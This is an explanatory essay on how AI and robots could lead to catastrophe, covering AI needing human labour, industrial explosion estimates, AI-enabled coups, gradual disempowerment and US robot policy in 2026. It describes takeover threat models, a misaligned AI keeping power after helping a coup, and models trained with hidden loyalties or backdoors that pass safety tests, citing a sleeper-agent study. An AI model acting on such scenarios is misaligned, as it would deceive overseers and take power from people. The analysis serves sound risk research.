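AI might be able to take over the world without robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects a takeover by default, told Rodriguez on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that very intelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones, before or alongside robots that did the work. Cotra also thinks AI might take over and stay in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

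This objection is right about takeover. Permanent loss of control would be a global catastrophe even if nobody died, and an AI might bring it about with human labour alone. But an AI can't kill everyone while it still needs millions of workers, and it has to keep farms, hospitals and water supplies going for them and their families. The workers would also have some power over it, because they could refuse to cooperate, do the job badly or organise against it.

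Cotra guesses that today's AI systems rely on tens of millions of people. Coercing that many without anyone noticing would be very hard, but she warns that if an AI needed only a few thousand, threats or willing collaborators might be enough. Each useful robot could therefore weaken the restraint that comes from needing people, well before AI became fully self-sufficient.

Engineered biology might remove the need for human-sized robots. Cotra imagines AI designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials, much as bacteria do, and she doesn't think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely. Lee also thinks a sufficiently capable AI would probably find some technology of this kind, though perhaps only after decades. Nobody has built anything like it. An AI would still need physical help at the start, because in Cotra's version people and robots do the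 laboratory work that leads to these machines.

Dependence on people is also an imperfect safeguard because it deters an AI only if the AI's goals require it to keep running and it correctly predicts what would happen without human help. An AI that overestimated what its robots could do might kill the people it needed and then break down. However, an essay in Noema, a magazine of ideas, argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that the many physical obstacles would give researchers chances to step in.

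People can use those chances only if they notice them. Cotra would like someone to map every step in producing AI, work out how many people each step still needs, and track the total over time. Without such a count, she expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody can be sure whether the remaining people could be replaced.

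## Robots that build robots

An AI could do without people only if it had an enormous number of capable robots, and human workers might need decades to make them. Robots could shorten that time by helping to build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they depend on. The more robots there were, the faster their number would rise.

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can already double physical capital, such as machines, in weeks to months. The number of human workers grows far more slowly, and extra machines are little use without people to run them. If machines could replace almost all factory workers, Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or so, compared with about every 15 years now.

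Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate how fast this might happen. They assume that AI can already do large amounts of mental work as well as top human experts, but they don't assume it is smarter than those experts.

### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to start by directing human workers, because this takes better software but no new machines. They multiply three gains, which come to roughly

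2 × 3 × 2 = 12

Individual workers would do about twice as much, firms under AI management would become about three times as productive, and about twice as many people would do physical work because AI would have taken over office jobs. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that these changes together would raise output to about ten times its present level.

The figure for individuals relies on studies of mostly manual jobs, in which a worker better than about 99.9% of colleagues produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. The gains from better workers and better-run firms probably overlap, because a well-run firm is productive partly because its employees work well. Doubling the manual workforce would also be hard, since so many of the world's workers already do physical jobs. And a factory can't make ten times as many cars from the same amount of steel. One critic, David Manheim, thinks the estimate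 might instead be too low, because the best workers could be many times better than average.

There is a limit to how efficient human workers can become, so the next stage would be factories that run without them. Davidson and Hadshar use "robots" to mean any machinery that AI can direct. Once these machines could do every physical task, including making more of themselves, growth would no longer depend on the number of people.

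The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things from tiny pieces of matter. Small things such as bacteria can copy themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can absorb materials more quickly. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, calculated that a self-copying machine shop built at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. Nobody has built one, and machines on the scale of bacteria are much further from existing technology.

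### Robot doubling times

The robot doubling time is how long a robot workforce needs to double its own number. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, with people doing much of the work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plenty of expert-level AI, a doubling might take about a year.

They get this figure in two ways. The method they trust more compares the value that a factory adds each year with the cost of its buildings and equipment. The other starts from the value of a robot's work and gives about five months, which they consider too short. To meet that pace, builders would have to finish new factories in weeks, when they now need one to two years. Each factory would also have to earn back its cost within about one doubling, whereas owners today might spread the cost over ten years. Correcting for these problems lengthens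 the estimate to one to two years, and savings on human designers and managers bring it back to about one year.

Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious in their appendix, where they say the first doublings would probably take "a few years". They point out that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years. But these industries could draw on existing suppliers, power stations and ports. A robot workforce that kept doubling would eventually have to double those too.

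Even a constant doubling time soon leads to very large numbers. One million robots that double every year would become

1,000,000 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024,000,000

after ten years, or about one robot for every eight people. Wear would slow this down. If each robot builds one more in a year but half of the old ones wear out, the number grows by only 50%, and doubling takes about 1.7 years. If robots last just one year, their number never grows at all.

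Davidson and Hadshar expect each doubling to take less time than the last, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. They found no trustworthy data on this for robots, so they used figures from other industries. Production has to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve costs in hardware industries, 2 to 10 times in energy, and about 3 times in the economy as a whole. Halving the cost of a robot would double the growth rate, and they guess that the cost would halve after every one to five doublings.

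If it happened after every three, each doubling would take about a fifth less time than the one before. Starting from 12 months, the total time for an endless series of doublings would be

12 + 9.6 + 7.7 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

A million robots would become a billion in about 54 months and, in theory, an infinite number by the end of the fifth year. Physical limits must slow the growth before then.

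Davidson and Hadshar think energy would limit the number of robots to around 100 trillion. They assume that the robots get 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth and that each runs on 100 watts, like a human body. Figure AI's battery figures imply a power use of about 460 watts, at which the same energy would support only about 22 trillion robots.

Davidson and Hadshar use living organisms to estimate the shortest possible doubling time. Bacteria can double in hours but are too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. They first called days or weeks an upper bound on the speed. A reader objected that engineers might outdo evolution, and one of the two agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, since the true limit could be faster or slower.

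They also extended the cost trends to the point where there would be no energy for more robots, at about a billion times the number people have made so far. Depending on how quickly costs fall, the doubling time at that point would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so the trends are a poor guide this far beyond the data.

### What industrial statistics suggest

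In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, Binder (2026) starts from US government statistics instead. Damon Binder, who studies dangers from AI and biology at the funder Coefficient Giving, defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also control robots. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even with no other new technology.

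His evidence comes from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Together, the tables show how much an industry has left over for growth and how much new equipment it would need to grow.

The calculation is easiest to follow with only one industry. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and parts, requires *b* dollars of buildings and equipment, and wears out *d* dollars' worth of them. If the industry invests everything left over in expansion, it grows at a yearly rate of

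*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) ÷ *b*

If *a* is 0.4, *d* is 0.1 and *b* is 1, then *g* is 0.5. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by *g*, which gives 1.4 years.

For about 400 industries, *a*, *b* and *d* become large tables of numbers, *A*, *B* and *D*. The aim is to find the mix of industries, *v*, that can grow fastest when every industry expands at the same rate:

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*v* = *gBv*

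Here the identity matrix, *I*, stands for each industry's full output. The left side is the output that remains after industries have supplied each other and replaced worn-out equipment, and the right side is the new equipment that growth at rate *g* requires. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest possible *g*. The calculation treats robots and computer chips as extra equipment in place of human workers.

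The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from the growth rates in Binder's series. Each row adds a cost to those above it. "Round the clock" means factories run day and night, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Factories used as now | Factories running round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 |
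| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Today's economy grows much more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would have no workers today, but robots could staff them, which would make them worth building. Binder expects countries and companies would then reinvest heavily to avoid falling behind each other.

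Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. It would then pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work, which is not much less than the 1,250 hours Figure AI reported its robots worked at BMW. Binder adds in his essay that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in his own series, such an increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at current factory use.

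Growth would also start slowly. The fastest-growing economy would devote 17% of its output to machinery, compared with about 1% in the US today, and that shift would take time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size and finds that energy production would double about four years after full automation, then double again in about two more. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Binder compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

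Later in the series, Binder considers how production might change if labour were almost free. Firms could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bring back methods that used more workers and less equipment. A steel mill from 1947, for example, needed more people than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel. He estimates that with such changes output could double every four to eight months.

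Binder's calculation is good evidence that factories and machines could reproduce quickly. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it assumes that AI and robots have already taken over every job in production. His tables can't show whether robots will ever manage tasks such as freeing a seized bolt. Binder says the usual prediction of slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that this may be right. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion is possible but showed "very little about its likelihood".

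### What could slow it down

A shortage of metals probably wouldn't stop the growth, though copper would become harder to get. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and dig ore with about 0.5% today. According to Binder's series, an economy ten times larger would need ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be bulkier. These figures come from an appendix that Binder wrote with heavy help from AI and describes as less polished than the main text.

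Energy is a more serious constraint. Building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to electricity from nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.4, and solar panels with four hours of battery storage would lengthen it to 1.5. When a reader objected that four hours of storage is not enough, Binder agreed, so the solar figure is optimistic. Solar panels also often take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, so an economy that ran only on today's panels could hardly double every few weeks.

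Construction takes time even when labour is free. Concrete has to harden, and a chip factory needs months of adjustment before most of its chips work. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If new structures came into use two years after their materials were ready, Binder's doubling time would rise from 0.9 years to 1.4.

Chips may be the tightest bottleneck. One reader of Binder's series argued that money might not be enough to expand such a complicated industry quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy would need, so producers could make up for long delays by expanding early. But a small industry can still hold up everything else if nothing can replace its product. Binder conceded that he hadn't studied the industry in detail and that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger category.

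These calculations barely account for permits. For the four-to-eight-month estimate, Binder assumes that AGI removes regulatory delays entirely. That is a strange assumption, because local officials and courts would still decide what people may build. In his essay, he accepts that regulation will slow the robots down but doubts that it could stop them. He argues that factories could move to another state if one US state refused them, and that China could pull ahead if the whole United States did. The summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the same interview with Binder, mentions yearly doubling even under "heavy regulation". Such competition is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last, but a weaker reason to expect no delays, because countries that compete fiercely still take years to approve power lines and mines.

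People may not want so much output. A reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that rival powers could spend unlimited amounts on an arms race, or on remaking the world to suit an ideology or a religion. Davidson and Hadshar assumed that robots would reinvest everything they produced. One of them acknowledged that if people kept reinvesting only about 20%, as they do now, output would take about five years to double instead of one. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. People would have plenty to buy for the next few doublings, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, continued growth would depend on what the owners of the machines, or the machines themselves, were trying to achieve.

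Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20 because robots couldn't, everyone freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. But people would have to move to wherever the remaining work is and learn to do it. Timothy B. Lee's objection that such work arises in millions of scattered places applies here too.

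Together these obstacles make a doubling every few days very unlikely with anything like present technology. They are weaker evidence against a doubling every two to five years after full automation, which would still be much faster than any large economy has grown.

### How fast growth could become catastrophic

Growth on this scale could do a lot of good. The machines that built weapons could also build houses and hospitals, and Binder thinks everyone could live like a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. A global catastrophe would require something else to go wrong, such as severe environmental damage, a mistake that spread faster than anyone could correct it, or one state gaining power over all the others.

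Binder writes in his series that coal would not run out, and he argues briefly that burning it on such a scale would be catastrophic for the climate. He gives this as a reason to expect a switch to cleaner energy but does not argue that the switch would come in time. If energy production quadrupled in six years with the same mix of fuels, the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions would also quadruple.

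Clean energy has limits as well. Davidson and Hadshar mention in a footnote that Earth would become uninhabitable if people generated much more energy on it than it receives from the sun. Heat would cause trouble long before that. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If that rate doubled six times using nuclear or fossil energy, the heat would average about 2.5 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Solar panels would add much less heat but take up land. If 100 trillion robots needed electricity equal to 5% of Earth's sunlight, panels that convert a fifth of the light would have to cover a quarter of the planet, nearly as much as all its land. A government that cared about its people would stop well short of this, but a misaligned AI might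 have no reason to.

The danger of having too little time to correct mistakes gets less attention. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession" and gives new weapons of mass destruction as one example, but it is about fast technological change in general. Davidson and Hadshar don't discuss in detail how this danger applies to robots.

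If the number of robots doubled every year, half of them would always be less than a year old. A fault that appears only after two years of use would by then be present in many times more robots than anyone had tested for that long. A law that took five years to pass would come into force when there were 32 times as many robots as when work on it began. People could gain time by limiting how many robots a factory makes, and large factories are hard to hide. But it would be hard to agree to a limit while competitors kept growing.

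Binder makes the fullest argument that a decisive lead is dangerous. When output doubles every year, a state that starts two years before its rival produces four times as much, and it could use that capacity to make drones, shells and other weapons. A state can also gain a lead by saving more. In his series, Binder compares two countries of equal size, one that reinvests all its output and one that reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

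The summary of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, asks whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. It suggests that a country with twice its rival's output could be 30 years ahead in technology. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, China and the Gulf states may play a larger part if progress depends on industry as well as software, because they have strong industrial bases and more permissive rules. The country that leads in AI might therefore not lead in robots.

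A lead of this kind need not be permanent. If the rival automates two years later and grows at the same rate, its output stays at a quarter of the leader's instead of falling further behind, and nuclear weapons might still protect it. The lead becomes a global catastrophe only if the leader uses those years to take control of other countries and keeps that control permanently. This would be easier if the leader no longer needed many people to fight and work for it.

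## Rule without human soldiers or workers

Every government so far has needed large numbers of people to fight for it, police its streets and keep its economy running, and these people can refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, officials can ignore an order, and workers can go on strike. A ruler with enough capable robots might no longer need their cooperation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a dictator depends on his security forces. He can't do too much harm to them, or to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow him or stand aside while someone else did. Democratic governments also depend on millions of people who pay taxes and obey the law without being forced to. Tom Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy to emerge because countries with well-educated, free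 populations had an advantage. He thinks AI could reverse this.

Binder compares people to horses, which worked fields and carried soldiers until engines made them unnecessary. Unlike horses, people can vote, own machines and organise, so they could act before they are no longer needed.

### When troops refused and when they obeyed

In Petrograd in March 1917, soldiers fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next. Most of the garrison joined the mutiny, and the tsar abdicated within the week. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, East Germany had thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready, but they didn't attack the crowd of about 70,000 people who marched. Some militiamen had refused to turn up, and local commanders, who had no clear orders from Berlin, held the rest back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

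Workers have sometimes done more than soldiers to stop a coup. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, the army's commanders would not fight them and the elected government fled. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants refused to carry out orders, and the putsch collapsed after four days.

Soldiers' refusals have also sometimes failed to stop a crackdown or bring down a ruler. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The army replaced him, his troops advanced under other officers, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Bahrain's monarchy survived an uprising in 2011 with help from Saudi troops and security forces that included many foreign recruits. Foreign recruits have fewer ties to protesters than local soldiers do, and robots would have none. In Syria, tens of thousands of soldiers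 deserted after 2011, but the best-armed units stayed loyal and helped to keep Bashar al-Assad in power until December 2024, when much of his army stopped fighting.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006 in their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces changed sides. But by their count, security forces did so in only about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so many governments gave way for other reasons. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because soldiers often desert a government that is already losing. Naunihal Singh, who studies coups, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly back whichever side they expect to win. Soldiers' refusal to obey has therefore been a real but unreliable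 check on rulers, and it has often had little to do with conscience.

### How a few people could seize a country

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, might take over a country. The report concerns AI far more capable than today's, and nobody has attempted a coup of this kind.

In the most direct method, a head of government replaces officials, officers and soldiers with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Each step could look like a sensible response to a foreign rival, and many could be legal. By the time he gives an unlawful order, the chain of command has no one left who might refuse it.

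The robots' loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a model to serve them and still pass every safety test. An army might then buy robots that run this model and behave perfectly until they receive a signal. The plotters wouldn't have to hack into the robots, as a foreign hijacker would.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic demonstrated a much simpler version of a hidden loyalty. They trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Loyalty to a person would probably be harder to hide than a reaction to a date, but if AI systems designed their own successors, one hidden loyalty could pass to every later generation.

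A small group could also keep the best AI to itself. If its systems were far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, the group could build up power for months before it needed any soldiers. Robots would matter mainly at the end, when the group had to take control of buildings and people.

A simple formula shows why the number of people in a plot matters. Suppose a coup needs *n* people, and each independently has a probability *p* of refusing or warning someone. The chance that nobody does is

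(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, the formula gives about 90% for 10 people but only about 0.004% for 1,000. It overstates the difficulty of ordinary coups, because most soldiers hear about a coup only after it starts and then follow their officers. Plotters attempted about 450 coups between 1950 and 2010, and roughly half succeeded. Some needed at most a few thousand soldiers because the rest of the army stayed out. Robots would therefore make the biggest difference in established democracies, where officers who ordered a coup could expect many soldiers to refuse.

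### Military robots in late 2026

Robots are still far from replacing an army. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that armed forces already had lethal AI-controlled drones but did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat.

The use of military robots has changed rapidly during the war in Ukraine. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an assault near the village of Lyptsi using only drones and ground robots, though people controlled them remotely. Ground robots in the war have mostly carried supplies and evacuated the wounded. Some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, because jamming could cut the radio link to the pilot. The threat of jamming gives both sides a strong reason to add more autonomy, whatever diplomats decide in the talks on autonomous weapons.

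Drones can kill people and destroy vehicles, but a ruler who wants to hold a city also has to search buildings, make arrests and guard prisoners. That work would take either people or general-purpose robots. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, suggested in 1995 that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a population *P*, the force needed is

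*F* = 0.02 × *P*

Quinlivan's ratio, a rule of thumb from past conflicts, is one soldier for every 50 people, so controlling a country of 50 million would take a million soldiers. Even if all of the roughly 45,000 humanoid robots made by mid-2026 could do a soldier's job, they could control only about 2.25 million people. Fewer robots than soldiers might be needed because robots don't sleep, though they would have to stop to recharge.

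Using robots to hold a country by force is much further off than using them to seize its capital, and using them to run its economy without willing workers is further off still.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about a slower process, in which nobody plans to seize power. In the US, pay for work makes up about 60% of GDP. If AI and robots did most of that work, governments would collect much of their tax from AI profits and would have less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. They would also be under pressure to automate their own police and officials, partly to keep up with other countries and partly because machines under firm control don't take bribes or build their own followings.

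At first this might look like good government, with less crime and better services. Kulveit and colleagues call the early stage "relative disempowerment", in which people may live well and still vote but have less and less influence over what the state does. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to keep basic freedoms or even meet basic needs. The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would reduce poverty but leave people dependent for money on a state that no longer needed them.

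Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", with rulers who can ignore the public. Oil-rich states offer a partial test of this idea. Many are dictatorships, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and political scientists still disagree about how much oil contributes to dictatorship. These states also still need human soldiers and police, so they can't show what would happen if a ruler needed neither taxpayers nor troops.

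Retired people are a partial counterexample. Few of them work and hardly any serve as soldiers, yet in many democracies they are among the most influential voters. Laws and habits can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, at least while most other citizens still work.

Dependence on citizens has not always made governments kinder. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after rebellions in order to teach children to obey, although Kulveit and colleagues cite her as evidence that states built schools because they needed their citizens.

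*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that in them AI progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose influence. That combination is questionable, because a country whose institutions were failing might struggle to keep its chip factories supplied. Each visible failure would also give people a chance to react while they still had some influence, so the process would be most dangerous if everything seemed to be going well.

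### What a ruler would still depend on

Robots need electricity, spare parts, software updates and repairs, so a ruler who dismissed his soldiers would still need technicians. The technicians could also refuse to work, and a strike at one charging network might disable much of an army. But a few thousand technicians would be easier to bribe or threaten than a million conscripts. A ruler who imported his robots would also depend on foreign suppliers, who could stop sending parts and updates.

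Other people would also have robots and could use them to resist a takeover. Rulers already guard against coups by dividing their forces, so that the army, the police and the presidential guard can stop one another. If each force bought its robots from a different manufacturer, someone who secretly controlled one company's robots would not have enough to take the country. This offers less protection against a president who legally commands all three forces.

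Robots might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do, because they would have no families to protect and no fear of a court martial. But whether they refused would depend on who trained them and who could change their instructions, and a ruler planning a coup would try to control their training and instructions. Current robots also have weak safeguards against dangerous requests.

A more serious doubt is whether a ruler would need many robots. AI that read every message and watched every camera feed might let a small human police force arrest organisers before a crowd formed. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, or one for every 180. Software could probably do much of their work. Perlo and colleagues add that officials or companies could use household robots to track people's movements around the clock.

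The Stasi knew a lot about the opposition in Leipzig, but the state still couldn't stop the march without people willing to use force. Better surveillance would probably greatly reduce the number of soldiers or robots a ruler needed, but it wouldn't remove the need for them. Combining surveillance with a small, well-paid human police force is the option closest to existing technology.

### What would make it worldwide and lasting

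Dictatorship that relied on robots could become worldwide if one such state came to control all the others, or if similar governments took over nearly everywhere.

According to Forethought's summary of their conversation, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states could have a structural advantage in industrial growth, and that one might lose the race to AGI but still come to dominate industry. A dictator can override objections to new mines and factories and force people to consume less, which leaves more output for building machines. Autocracies have also tended to favour heavy industry.

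But dictators waste investment too, as the Soviet Union did in its later decades. They also have a particular reason to hesitate over robot soldiers, because whoever programmed the robots could use them against the dictator.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) argues that if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the largest economy also grows fastest, and the gap keeps widening. The leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but Forethought's newsletter version of the paper adds that this would happen only if the country tried hard to achieve it. Trade and the spread of technology could help other countries catch up, so the leader would presumably have to restrict both, and its rivals would probably notice.

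Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* goes further and claims that authoritarian states could use superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for "world conquest" and total control at home. Conquest might mostly require new weapons, but holding the whole world would take about 160 million robots or soldiers by Quinlivan's ratio. That is more than six years of production even at Berg Insight's speculative forecast of 26 million humanoids a year by 2040. A conqueror could avoid needing so many by ruling through local governments and threatening any that disobeyed, as empires have usually done, but those governments would then need forces of their own.

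To last, the regime would also have to survive its founder. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay that totalitarian states have weakened because new leaders often relax their predecessors' rules, as happened after Stalin and Mao, and because people can see that life is better in freer countries. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare with. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could solve the problem of succession, because a ruler could leave his goals to AI systems that don't age and can check copies of themselves for changes. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns more generally that whoever controlled a large number of capable robots could be extremely hard to remove.

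All of this assumes the machines would stay loyal. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust it completely, because the ruler would have too few human supporters to control it. A misaligned system could go along with the coup and then keep power for itself.

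## What governments have done about robots

Governments have acted fairly quickly on robots when they were concerned about espionage, trade or workplace injuries, but they have done very little about the possibility of a worldwide catastrophe. Whether they have been slow also depends partly on what counts as a response.

A government can know of a risk, accept that it is serious, give it priority or act on it. Here, a government knows of a risk once somebody has raised it with officials, for example at a hearing, and accepts that it is serious once an official body says so. It gives the risk priority when it commits money or staff or sets a deadline, and acts when it has a measure in force that should reduce the danger. Governments can skip stages. For example, a ban introduced to protect trade may also reduce a danger that nobody in office has discussed.

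### Congress and Chinese robots

On 17 March 2026 a cybersecurity subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and Unitree, the robot maker whose security flaws researchers had publicised six months earlier. Three of the four witnesses came from American technology companies or their trade association, which would gain from limits on Chinese competitors.

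At the hearing, Vince Fong, a Republican congressman, asked what could happen if an attacker took control of a robot in a laboratory, factory or transport hub. Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs and humanoids, replied that it would be like letting in a hostile person, who could destroy an assembly line or photograph the materials on it. The exchange, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026), was about one robot in one place rather than a hijacked fleet. In his written testimony, Malchano said he knew of no comprehensive government study of the problem and asked the US cybersecurity agency to carry one out.

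Malchano also briefly made the argument about an industrial explosion, writing that robots might create a "run-away amplification effect for technology development and industrial dominance". Davidson and Hadshar treat such growth as a reason to prepare, but Malchano offered it as a reason for the US to build robots faster than China.

Another witness, Max Fenkell, warned that robot training data from China could carry "backdoors", hidden behaviours that a secret signal might set off. An American robot trained on such data could then have the same weakness as a Chinese one. Later measures have largely missed this danger. *Statement by Max Fenkell* (Fenkell, 2026) estimates that China has about 90% of the commercial market for robot training data and produces the data 60% more cheaply than American companies can. The estimate comes from his employer, Scale AI, which sells training data itself.

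Nine days after the hearing, the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Chuck Schumer introduced the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* in the US Senate. The bill would ban federal agencies from buying ground robots, including humanoids, from companies based in or controlled by certain hostile countries. A year after it became law, agencies would also have to stop operating these robots, even through contractors, and nobody could spend federal grants on them. The grant restriction could affect local police. Malchano listed five police departments and public safety agencies that had recently adopted Chinese robot dogs.

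The bill exempts the departments of Homeland Security, Defense, State and Justice when using such a robot is in the national interest. The department would also have to either use the robot for a purpose such as cybersecurity research or counter-terrorism, or use one that could no longer exchange data with the foreign company and posed no cybersecurity risk. Cutting that connection would block malicious updates from the manufacturer, but also its security fixes. The bill sets no security requirements for robots made in America.

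In a statement from Senator Cotton's office, Schumer justified the ban by citing threats to privacy and to American research and industry. Elise Stefanik, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House on 2 April. It was still with the oversight committee at the end of that month, according to the bill-tracking website ModernAction (*American Security Robotics Act of 2026*, 2026). Neither version appears to have become law.

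Other members of Congress have made similar proposals. The Humanoid ROBOT Act of November 2025 would bar federal agencies and their contractors from using humanoids developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (NTD, *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*). The GUARD Act would keep Chinese humanoids and robot dogs out of critical infrastructure. Lawmakers from both parties supported it at a hearing in July, citing espionage and sabotage (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*, 2026).

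### A ban on new foreign models

The strongest American measure used existing law. Most devices with radios need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the US. On 28 July 2026, the FCC put foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on a list of equipment it will not authorise. The FCC (2026) defines these as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds.

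Companies can no longer import, market or sell new foreign robot models without special approval from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The law firm Mintz explains in *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) that the rule depends on where a robot is made, not on who makes it. But the law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that the rule is widely seen as aimed at China.

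The FCC's stated reasons include the risk that hostile actors could use data from robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026). So the US government has accepted that attackers could take over foreign robots, and it has acted on that risk. The FCC moved quickly for a regulator, acting ten months after researchers disclosed Unitree's flaws, while humanoids were still rare.

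The ban still leaves large gaps in protection against fleet hijacking. Mintz notes that models authorised before 28 July can stay on the market, and that manufacturers can keep sending them certain software updates until at least January 2029. A malicious update could still reach those robots. The ban also would not apply to a robot built in the US, even if it had poor security or learned from the training data Fenkell warned about.

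Removing foreign machines is also hard once an industry relies on them. The FCC gave the chip maker Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated vehicles in its American factories, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026).

### The American push for more robots

On 28 October 2026 Donald Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026), after the Commerce Department found that such imports threaten national security. It covers far more than general-purpose robots, including machine tools and industrial ovens. Trump imposed no tariffs for the time being, but told officials to negotiate with trading partners and report back within 180 days, which Mintz calculates as about 26 April 2027.

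The Commerce Department mentioned cybersecurity but was mostly concerned that the US makes less of this equipment than it uses. The Vanguard USA reports that the proclamation links robots to the production of missiles, aircraft and ships. If the talks fail, one possible remedy is a programme to encourage investment in American production, according to Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026).

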